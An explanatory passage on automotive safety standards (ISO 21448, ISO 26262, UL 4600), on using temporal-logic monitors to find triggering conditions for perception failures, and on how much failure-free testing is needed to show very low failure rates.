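ISO 21448, *Safety of the intended functionality*, covers hazards that arise even though no part of the car is broken, such as when a neural network runs without a software error but does not recognise an overturned truck. The older standard ISO 26262 covers faults in the car's electronic systems.

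According to *Monitoring of Perception Systems*, the 2019 edition of ISO 21448 deals mainly with unexpected operating conditions, gives general advice on development and assumes that a human supervises the car. In 2022, ISO replaced it with a full standard that also covers higher levels of automation. This standard requires developers to look for conditions that trigger hazards, reduce the risk and justify why the remaining risk is acceptable, but it does not require temporal logic. UL 4600, a standard for highly automated vehicles, also leaves the method open but requires a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence.

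Temporal formulas can help find triggering conditions. For example, a developer could run Mallick and colleagues' pedestrian rule on thousands of hours of unlabelled driving data and look for weather or lighting in which violations are more frequent.

Formulas are much weaker evidence that the remaining risk is acceptable. According to the thesis, safety-critical systems often have to meet their requirements with a probability between 1 − 10⁻⁶ and 1 − 10⁻⁹, and its own results fall far short of this. To show with 95% confidence that a failure occurs less than once in a million cases, a developer needs about three million independent cases without a failure. Even passing a sanity condition in all of them would not rule out consistent errors.
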